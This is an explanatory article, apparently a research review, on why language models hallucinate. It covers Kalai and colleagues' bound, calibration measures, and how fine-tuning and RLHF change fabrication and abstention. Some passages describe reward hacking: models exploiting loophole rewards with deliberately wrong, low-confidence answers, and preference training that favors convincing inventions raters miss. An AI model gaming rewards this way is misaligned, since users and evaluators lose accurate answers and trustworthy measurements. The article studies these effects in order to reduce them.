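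In the proof, each false statement that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, and that probability counts toward the model's error rate. Suppose the classifier rejects true statements that make up 30% of the training distribution. If δ is zero, the model puts 30% of its probability on statements below the threshold. The true statements among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so nearly all of the 30% falls on false ones.

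Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, when δ isn't zero, the model could lower its loss just by scaling the probabilities of all its high-probability statements up or down together. Kalai and colleagues expect ordinary training to make such an easy improvement.

### Birthdays that appear only once

The bound is most useful for facts without a pattern. A model can learn to spell from examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If a person is missing from the training data, the model can't tell the true date from the 364 false ones. The valid responses are the true date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

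Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often people whose birthdays are missing from the training data come up. The chance that the next item is new is roughly the share of items in the sample that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a training set has 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it. Then about 20% of further birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays the set doesn't contain, and a calibrated base model should make errors on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The birthdays that appear once indicate how many are missing, but they aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, since it can memorize a fact from a single mention.

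The full theorem includes a correction for the size of the training set. With *N* training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ once-seen share − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With a once-seen share of 20% and δ at zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of about 18% for 100 million examples, but only 8% for a million. For 100,000 examples, it guarantees no minimum. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate doesn't have to be much higher than the once-seen share. With 100 million examples, a suitable algorithm would almost certainly keep the error rate to about 20%.

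These results assume that the training data contains no false statements, that each fact has only one wording, and that the right answers are random and independent of each other. Real training data contains falsehoods, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher. The results also assume that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training data, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when they don't. That seems less certain, because people who ask mostly about celebrities will get fewer wrong birthdays than the theorem suggests, while a benchmark of obscure questions will produce more.

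Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to a model being poorly suited to the task, rather than to missing facts. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells out the word and gets the right answer, 1. The same inequality covers these errors, because a model that can't count letters is also bad at classifying statements about letter counts.

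### How a tuned model can escape the bound

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound because its δ is large. Suppose 1% of the responses in the training text are "I don't know". The model puts all its probability on that response, so δ is 0.99. As a classifier it rejects every true date, so 2 · err_iiv is also 0.99, and the bound falls below zero. But the model is useless as a model of text because it assigns zero probability to every date in the training data, which makes its pretraining loss infinite.

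Tuning can move a model partway in this direction. Web pages that mention a birthday usually give the date, so a base model trained on them learns to give dates. Developers can train the model to decline instead, which lowers its error rate and raises δ. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a program that never hallucinates because it looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) claims that every computable language model must hallucinate, but its main proof counts any output other than the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know".

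The theorem doesn't imply that tuned models must be overconfident. δ compares a model's output with its training text, but someone deciding whether to trust an answer wants to know how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that answers only when nearly certain, and is then nearly always right, could have a large δ without being overconfident. Only experiments can show whether tuning damages the match between confidence and accuracy.

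### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers usually summarize the mismatch as expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. Here is an example with 100 answers in two bins:

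| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points. The figure depends partly on how researchers choose the bins.

A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate or give unhelpful confidence scores. A model that is right 10% of the time and always 10% confident has an ECE of zero. The model in the table was right 69% of the time, so it could also get an ECE of zero by giving every answer 69% confidence, but nobody could then tell which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence gives an AUROC of 50%. A model that declines the questions it is least confident about depends on this ranking more than on the exact percentages.

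Researchers also have to decide what counts as the model's confidence. They can use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which works well when the answer is a single letter. With free-form answers, the probability is split among wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They can instead ask the question many times, group the answers by meaning, and use the share of the most common one. Or they can ask the model to state a percentage. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in their 2026 review, a model can be well calibrated on token probabilities, which most users don't see, and badly calibrated in the percentages it states, or the reverse.

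### Token probabilities before and after tuning

The best-known evidence that tuning damages calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which charted the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The base model was well calibrated, and the tuned model was less so. Abstention can't explain the loss, because the model had to choose A, B, C or D. But the same tuning sharply raised GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

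An earlier experiment suggests that the damage tuning does to calibration can be easy to correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, even on TruthfulQA. An RLHF-tuned model looked badly miscalibrated on the same kind of test, but raising its temperature to 2.5 made its calibration fairly good on three evaluations.

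Raising the temperature spreads out the probabilities without changing their order. If a model gives "true" 95% and "false" 5%, a temperature of 2.5 changes these to about 76% and 24%. The most probable answer stays the same, so choosing it is just as accurate as before. The tuned model had apparently kept much of the base model's information about which answers were doubtful, but expressed it in probabilities that were too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment, and they warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature adjustment can't undo.

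Later methods refine this repair. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a separate temperature for each token because RLHF's effect on calibration varies. They report better calibration than earlier methods on three benchmarks, while keeping RLHF's performance gains. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence to adjust a tuned model's. With the small base model Gemma 3 12B, this method cut GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned on examples and preferences, it cut ECE on medical exam questions from 25.2% to 5.4%.

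Tuning doesn't always make calibration worse. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen3 using three ways of estimating confidence. The tuned versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC with all three, across model sizes. Qwen3's tuning may have been better for calibration than GPT-4's. The prompts could also have favored the tuned models, since a base model that doesn't follow the requested format can score poorly for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

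Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration, and they attribute part of the damage to the conversational format. But theirs is a position paper without new experiments, and their main evidence for the general claim is OpenAI's GPT-4 result. Since the recent model reports they reviewed don't report calibration, outsiders have little evidence about how tuning affects it in today's leading commercial models.

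### Can a base model recognize its own mistakes?

A base model that is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions may still fail to recognize when it should decline to answer. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse. Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and 20 worked examples in the prompt didn't help.

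The researchers also had the models answer questions and then judge whether their own answers were true. Without examples, the models usually gave "true" a probability near 50%. With examples, their judgments were reasonably calibrated, and answers the largest model rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall.

Finally, they trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. A model trained on trivia questions did this well for new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.86, but scored only 0.61 on a story completion task, not much better than chance. When the researchers added story completion and two other tasks to the training, its AUROC there rose to 0.85. So a model can learn to predict which questions it will get wrong, but its predictions may be unreliable on unfamiliar tasks. This suggests one reason why a tuned model might decline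 sensibly on some subjects and guess on others.

### Agreement across repeated answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested calibration on questions with free-form answers. They ran more than 650 evaluations of base and tuned models from several families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each question, they put five worked examples in the prompt and sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1. They took the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that answer was right.

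When the base models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated, whatever their size. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. On this measure, an overconfident model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, so a user who asks twice to check may be falsely reassured.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration with an argument similar to Kalai and colleagues' about δ. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's answers agree, the common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its pretraining loss by making that answer a little less likely, but it would have to adjust its probabilities from the first word, before it has written the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that a base model would be calibrated only if it could easily learn to predict the spread of its own answers from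 the question alone. They tested this by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models, and the models that could predict their own answers most easily were also the best calibrated.

Step-by-step reasoning disrupted calibration on the mathematics problems because a model that works through a problem usually can't predict its answer in advance. With reasoning, the base models were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts ended in other answers.

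The argument depends on training with the next-token loss, which supervised fine-tuning also uses. Reinforcement learning doesn't use it, and neither does direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on ranked pairs of answers. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral 7B with a version that had supervised fine-tuning and a version that had also gone through DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This result fits the theory, though it comes from only one family of models. It also agrees with *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), in which DPO gave the worst calibration of the four methods compared.

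Overconfidence of this kind can come with fewer errors. Suppose that, for each question in a set, a calibrated base model gives one answer 70% of the time, and that this answer is right for 70% of the questions. If each question is asked once, the model will be right on between 49% and 58% of them, depending on how often its less common answers are right. If tuning makes the model always give its most common answer, it will be right on 70% of them without having learned anything new. But it now gives the same answer every time, so its confidence, measured by that consistency, is 100%, which is 30 points too high.

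Real tuning may not be this simple, but Kadavath and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's predictions on the behavior that earns the most reward. Comparing the two models at temperature 0 would remove this advantage, because both would then give their most probable answers.

### What models say about their confidence

Damage to the calibration of a model's token probabilities doesn't necessarily extend to the confidence it states. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested five chat models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat. GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after a temperature adjustment. Token probabilities alone can therefore understate how well a chat model judges its own reliability. The test included no base models, so it doesn't show whether tuning improved the calibration of stated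 confidence.

People rarely ask for a percentage, however, and usually go by the wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project, scored different wordings, and compared the scores with how often people relied on them:

| Wording | How often people relied on it | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 86% | 4.03 |
| With an expression of certainty | 89% | 0.82 |
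| With an expression of doubt | 10% | −1.86 |

Under the usual reward model formula, the plain statement's lead of 5.9 points over the doubtful one would mean a probability of more than 99% that it is preferred. A chat model trained to maximize these scores would learn to leave out its doubts, but not to insist that it was certain, since that also lowered the score. OpenAI's contractors had instructions to reward humility, and InstructGPT hedged too much, so the effect of preference training on wording seems to depend on what the people ranking the answers were looking for.

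The same researchers also raised the models' temperature to the maximum, but the models still favored expressions of certainty over those of doubt. An adjustment that fixes the calibration of multiple-choice probabilities may therefore leave the wording that users read just as overconfident.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward depends on the model's stated confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training in which a model gives both an answer and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. An ordinary reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence, so the model has no incentive to state its confidence accurately.

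An alternative is to penalize the squared gap between the model's stated confidence, *c*, and the outcome. The penalty is then (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and *c*² for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average penalty is lowest when it states *c* = *p*. But a model can avoid almost all of the penalty by giving an answer that is almost certainly wrong and stating a confidence near zero. Damani and colleagues prevented this by adding a point for a right answer, which makes the reward 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. The table shows the average reward for a model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

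| Reward | Best answer, stated at 60% | Deliberately wrong answer, stated near 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.60 | 0 |
| Calibration only | −0.24 | about 0 |
| Both | 0.36 | about 0 |

With the combined reward, a model that states its confidence accurately earns *p*² on average, so it does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating its confidence accurately. If the calibration penalty is larger than the bonus for a right answer, the loophole returns for some questions. Tan and colleagues also prove that averaging Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers over many confidence thresholds produces rewards without the loophole.

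Tan and colleagues credit Damani and colleagues with the first successful use of reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and calibration together. In their own experiments, on mathematics problems and questions about supplied documents, models exploited some of the rewards that had loopholes, while rewards without loopholes were harder to exploit. When rewards penalized overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse, models tended to err in the direction that was penalized less. These results are good evidence that miscalibration after reinforcement learning depends largely on what developers choose to reward.

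A model trained this way may still give a wrong birthday and report 5% confidence in it. Its developer can use better calibration to reduce false answers by setting a confidence cutoff below which the model declines to answer.

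## Which kinds of tuning reduce fabrication, and which increase it?

Tuning tends to reduce fabrication when it trains a model to use facts it already knows and to decline questions it can't answer. It tends to increase fabrication when the example answers contain many facts that are new to the model, or when a wrong guess earns at least as much reward as "I don't know". Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each have either effect, so it's hard to predict the result from the method alone.

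### Schulman's argument

In April 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a talk in Berkeley on why chat models make things up. He treated a base model as a store of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it how to answer from that store. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported two of his examples. If the tuning data pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi", a model that already has this fact stored learns to answer from it. If the data pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer *Solo*, a model with no stored information about the film learns to guess, even though the example answer is correct.

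The people who write the examples can't prevent this by checking their facts, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model learns from a larger model's answers, because the small model would learn to give those answers without having the larger model's knowledge.

Yoav Goldberg (2023) explained the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limiting it to questions that a model must answer from memory. If the model doesn't know the answer in a training example, it may memorize that one answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalize and learn to make up answers. A model trained to imitate another model's "I don't know" may develop the opposite fault and decline questions it could have answered.

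Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers instead. Most made-up answers are wrong, so if the scoring is accurate, it should teach the model to answer from information it already has or abstain. Schulman wanted to use demonstrations to show the model how to express doubt or challenge a premise, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

One reader of Goldberg's post objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT results showed the opposite, because the model with only supervised fine-tuning made up details least often. But OpenAI measured those rates only on closed-domain tasks, which Goldberg's argument doesn't cover.

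Fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so other readers asked why the model wouldn't learn that the film is called *Solo*. To answer them, researchers needed to find out what happens when tuning adds new facts.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this with short questions about people, places and works, such as "Where is Paris located?" The researchers first estimated which answers Google's base model PaLM 2-S already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, once at a temperature of 0 and 16 times at 0.5 for each set, or 170 times in all. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

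- Well known: always right at a temperature of 0.
- Partly known: sometimes right at a temperature of 0.
- Weakly known: right only in some of the answers at 0.5.
- Unknown: never right.

Next they fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of question-answer pairs and tested it on other questions. The table gives the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly, either when it did best on a separate development set or after 50 passes through the training data.

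| Training examples | All test questions, best point | All test questions, after 50 passes | Well-known questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Partly known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix of all four | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

These models answered every question, so each point of lost accuracy means one more point of wrong answers. The last column covers only questions that the base model had always got right. After 50 tuning passes through correct answers that it didn't know, the model got nearly half of those questions wrong.

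The damage from unknown facts appeared late in training. The model learned these facts much more slowly than known ones, and it did best after five to ten passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the data made almost no difference at that point, but a large difference after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship with a linear formula:

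accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and *U* is the same share for unknown examples. If half of the training set is unknown, the model should lose about 4 points by learning all of that half. A model trained on such a mix lost 4.2 points between its peak and the end of training.

When the model learned unknown facts, its accuracy also fell on seven types of fact that the researchers had left out of the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had picked up a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for, as Schulman had argued.

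But the same experiment shows how supervised fine-tuning can make a model more accurate. Training on partly known facts gave the best results overall. On test questions that the model partly knew, this training raised accuracy to 70%, compared with 60% after training on well-known facts. The model became better at retrieving facts it had previously recalled only under some prompts. It declined no questions, so higher accuracy meant fewer wrong answers.

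Gekhman and colleagues used only one model and only short answers, but they point to similar findings elsewhere. Ghosal and colleagues (2024) found that tuning on well-known facts produced more factual models than tuning on obscure ones. *FLAME* (2024) compared tuning a model on text written by the base model itself with tuning it on text written by a version that could look things up. The second approach produced a less factual model, which Gekhman and colleagues attribute to the new facts in the text. A developer who researches training answers more thoroughly to improve them could therefore make the model worse.

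### A habit of guessing, or damage to memory?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models on 8,000 well-known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts that the base model had known well. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before tuning.

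The smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, learned the question-and-answer format in one or two passes and reached 93% on the test facts. As it learned the unknown facts, its score fell to 78%. When the training data contained only known facts, its score stayed at about 96%, so the loss came from the new facts and not from fine-tuning itself.

The researchers then tested whether tuning had taught the model to guess or had damaged its stored facts. They invented thousands of places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were only learning to guess, both kinds of name should do equal harm, because it had no stored facts about either.

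Accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points with a million blended names, but by no more than 4 with random identifiers, however many the researchers added. They also made names in between by replacing one or two tokens of a blended name with pieces of a random identifier. The table shows the results for 10,000 invented places of each type. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of the invented names and those of real cities, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

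| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Blended, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Blended, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Blended | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference. A model represents similar names in similar ways, so an update that places Bergadena in Greece also makes Greece a more likely answer for Milan. In their simplified mathematical account, the change in Milan's score for Greece is proportional to the overlap between the two names' representations. Training the model to place an identifier in Greece therefore has little effect on Milan's score if the identifier overlaps little with any real city.

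I find this convincing as an account of why the model forgets, but less convincing as a refutation of Schulman. A habit of guessing could also depend on how closely a question resembles those used in tuning. A model might learn to guess when a question contains a random identifier, but not when it asks about a real city. The invented places also all involved one type of fact, which country a place is in, so they don't explain why the earlier loss spread to quite different questions.

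More importantly, Schulman was worried about what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, while both experiments mainly measured the loss of answers it had known. Forgetting answers and becoming more willing to guess can each happen without the other, and either would raise the count of wrong answers.

### The same data with different results

Because the damage comes from learning new facts, a developer can reduce it without changing the data. Kaplan and colleagues tried two ways to do this.

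One approach was to train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freeze the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The model learned the right answer format but only 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the facts it already knew. Training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as training the whole model.

The other was self-distillation, which lets the model learn new facts while limiting changes to its other outputs. The researchers trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a copy. They then continued training on all the data, penalizing the model when its token probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model's accuracy on old facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, and it learned the new facts nearly as well as before.

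Methods that limit changes to the weights instead of changes to the outputs worked less well. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) had done less harm than full fine-tuning in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, but it gave little protection in these tests. In the earlier experiments, LoRA may have changed mostly the model's style. If a model learns as many new facts through LoRA as through full fine-tuning, it may forget as many old ones.

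Both remedies also worked on ordinary tuning data. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers written by another model. Schulman had warned about this kind of imitation. Kaplan's team measured the model's accuracy on facts related to the data and how often an automatic judge preferred its responses on the AlpacaEval test.

| Model | Factual accuracy | Responses preferred |
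|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Standard fine-tuning made the model slightly less accurate, while the other two methods made it more accurate. All three methods used the same examples, and the judge rated all three tuned models as better assistants. So we can't tell from the tuning data alone whether a tuned model makes more factual errors than its base model.

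Standard fine-tuning also raised accuracy at first, but the model ended 7.4 points below 86.9%, the best score at any point in the runs. A developer who stopped training earlier might have reported a gain instead of a loss.

These differences are only a few points and come from one small model. Kaplan and colleagues note that models sometimes fail to state facts they have stored, so tuning may have made some facts harder to recall rather than erased them.

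### Teaching a model to decline

Most of these experiments did not give the model the option to say it didn't know. In another test, Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half known and half unknown, and replaced every unknown answer with "I don't know". The table gives rounded results per hundred test questions, calculated from the published accuracy and response rates.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
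|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers, best point | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Real answers, after 50 passes | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, best point | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, after 50 passes | 34 | 21 | 44 |

Training on the new labels cut wrong answers by more than half but also lost about 7 right answers per hundred questions. If the first model had declined 41 questions at random, it would have kept about 25 right answers and 33 wrong ones, so the new labels taught the model something about which questions it couldn't answer. They also nearly eliminated the harm from training for too long.

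This result qualifies Schulman's argument. Supervised fine-tuning can train a model to decline sensibly if the developer first finds out which questions the model can answer correctly. The contractors who wrote InstructGPT's examples didn't have this information, but a developer with access to the base model can get it by asking it each question many times.

Gekhman and colleagues summarize a finding by Kang and colleagues (2024) that suggests why the labels matter so much. When a tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, its response resembles the labels on the unknown examples in its tuning data. It gives a specific name or date if those labels were specific names and dates, and tends to say "I don't know" if the labels were "I don't know".

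*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) tests reinforcement learning for the same purpose. The starting model was Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, so the results compare one tuned model with another. The unanswerable questions can't be answered because something in them is missing or wrong, such as a request for *x*² + *y* that never defines *y*, not because the model lacks a fact.

They first fine-tuned the model on 4,600 worked examples, some of which declined to answer and explained what was missing. They then used reinforcement learning on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows:

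| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | not possible | 0 | 0.3, or 1 with a correct explanation |

On the paper's own benchmark, the trained model declined 68% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, declined 52%. The next table shows how the training choices affected the result. All figures are percentages, and the figure for wrong answers is 100 minus the figures for right and declined answers.

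| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Answerable: wrong | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 32.4 | 9.4 |
| Worked examples only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 27.3 | 51.9 |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5 | 0.5 | 32.0 | 4.4 |
| No penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1 | 36.2 | 17.7 | 82.4 |
| Full method | 57.2 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 68.1 |

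The model trained without unanswerable questions had the highest accuracy in the table, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it. But it gave as many wrong answers as the starting model, almost never declined, and tried to answer 96% of the unanswerable questions. So reinforcement learning doesn't teach a model to recognize its limits unless the reward makes declining worthwhile in at least some cases.

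The full method doesn't reward that kind of self-knowledge either. When a question has an answer but the model can't supply it, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1. Declining with an exact explanation of what is missing therefore has the higher expected reward only if the model's estimated probability that the question is unanswerable is above 50%. With a poor explanation, which earns 0.3, the threshold rises to 77%. These rewards suit faulty mathematics problems, but applied to questions about birthdays they would encourage the model to invent a date.

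Goldberg had proposed a different order of rewards for factual questions, with a high score for a right answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. He also foresaw that reinforcement learning can't reward a model for saying "I don't know" if the model never says it. Liang and colleagues used an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards, so at least one sample has to decline before training can reinforce declining. Their starting model already declined some questions, and reinforcement learning without the worked examples still raised the refusal rate on unanswerable questions to 65%. Without those examples, though, the model mostly failed to learn how to explain its refusals, and gave a correct explanation for only 8.5% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 55% for the full method.

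Prompting also increased refusals. With five examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the starting model declined 59% of unanswerable questions. Training raised refusals by 59 points on the researchers' own benchmark, but by only 9 and 10 points on two benchmarks they hadn't used for training. The larger gain probably reflects some familiarity with the benchmark's kinds of question, since most of its questions came from the same sources as the worked examples.

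### How preference rewards can favor convincing errors

Liang and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could check responses automatically. RLHF relies on people's preferences instead. According to The Decoder, Schulman acknowledged that this rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that the people ranking answers often lack the information to check them.

Suppose raters compare a plain answer with a fuller one that includes an invented detail. They prefer the fuller answer 70% of the time if they don't notice the invention, and 10% of the time if they do. If they notice one invention in five, they'll prefer the fuller answer 58% of the time (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10%), and the reward model will learn to score it higher. If they notice half, they'll prefer it only 40% of the time, and the reward model will learn to score it lower. In this example, training encourages invention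 if raters notice fewer than a third of the inventions, and discourages it if they notice more.

Some inventions are also easier to catch than others. With the same preferences, an invention that raters notice 80% of the time wins only 22% of comparisons, while one that they notice 10% of the time wins 64%. Training would therefore discourage obvious inventions and encourage convincing ones. If a model went from ten obvious and ten convincing inventions per hundred answers to two obvious and eighteen convincing, it would make up just as much as before, but raters would notice between three and four inventions instead of nine. If the same raters evaluated the model, they would report that it hallucinated much less.

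In his dissertation, Eric Mitchell similarly writes that annotators often prefer an eloquent response to a more factual one, which leads to "models optimized for rhetoric rather than truth". He developed two training methods that take their signal about factual correctness from the model itself instead of human annotators.

Some earlier results fit this account. People often accepted wrong answers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, and OpenAI's contractors preferred the reinforcement learning models to the supervised one even though they marked more hallucinations in the former. However, the contractors marked hallucinations only on closed-domain tasks but gave preferences on every kind of task, so they may have preferred the models for other reasons. None of these results directly shows that preference training makes a model's errors harder to detect. To test that, researchers would have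 to measure how often people catch errors before and after the training.

Schulman also criticized rankings for not showing how much better one answer is than another. This matters a great deal for abstention. Suppose a reward model gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Guessing then earns more reward on average than abstaining if the chance of being right is above 50%. If "I don't know" gets −0.8 instead, the threshold falls to 10%. Both reward models rank the three replies in the same order, so even rankings that are always correct give the developer little help in choosing between the two thresholds.

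### Explaining the conflicting results

These experiments may explain some of the disagreements between comparisons of base and tuned models. In Huang and colleagues' tests, tuning lowered factuality scores for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3. Gekhman and colleagues report that Llama 3's developers took care to align the tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining. If so, the Llama 3 models should have lost fewer facts. Much else changed between the two generations, so this is only a plausible explanation.

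But matching the examples to the model's knowledge doesn't teach it to decline. In Guo and Tan's tests, tuning made Llama 3 8B decline fewer questions and describe more things that don't exist. A model trained mainly on questions it can answer, with few examples of declining, would probably do this. The tuned Qwen2.5 7B treated fewer nonexistent things as real than its base model did. It may have seen more examples with false premises or missing information, but Guo and Tan didn't examine its tuning data.

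The number of passes through the data may explain part of the InstructGPT results. OpenAI's supervised model, trained for 16 passes through its examples, made up few details when it worked from a supplied text but did slightly worse than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, where it had to answer from memory. Long training on human-written answers could produce this pattern by teaching the model to stick to a text while weakening its recall of facts. OpenAI didn't test this, and the number of passes after which PaLM 2-S and Qwen2.5 began to lose facts may differ for GPT-3. A direct test would compare the 16-pass model with the one trained for only two passes, using questions that GPT-3 could already answer.

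## What changes inside the model when it is tuned?

Tuning seems to use a signal that the base model already has. In the few models examined so far, the base model's internal activity differs between names it has facts about and names it doesn't, and the same activity affects whether the chat-tuned version declines to answer. Tuning changes how the model declines much more than it changes this signal, and it adds some features that the base model appears to lack.

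### Features and steering

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, 2,560 of them in the small model Qwen3-4B. A feature is a direction in the space of these lists that tracks a concept, such as sports or an unfamiliar name. The direction is also a list of numbers, and one simple way to measure the feature's strength is to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. If the token's list were (1, 2) and the feature's direction were (0.6, 0.8), the strength would be 0.6 + 1.6, or 2.2.

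A feature that is strong whenever a model declines to answer might contribute to the refusal or just accompany it. Researchers can test this by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity, or removing the direction, and seeing how the output changes. This is called steering. In the example, adding five times the direction raises the feature's strength to 7.2, and subtracting 2.2 times lowers it to zero.

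### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. They used sparse autoencoders trained on the activity of the base versions of Google's Gemma 2. These networks break a model's activity down into a few features from a large collection.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They found single features in the middle layers that separated known from unknown names across all four types. One was active for Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

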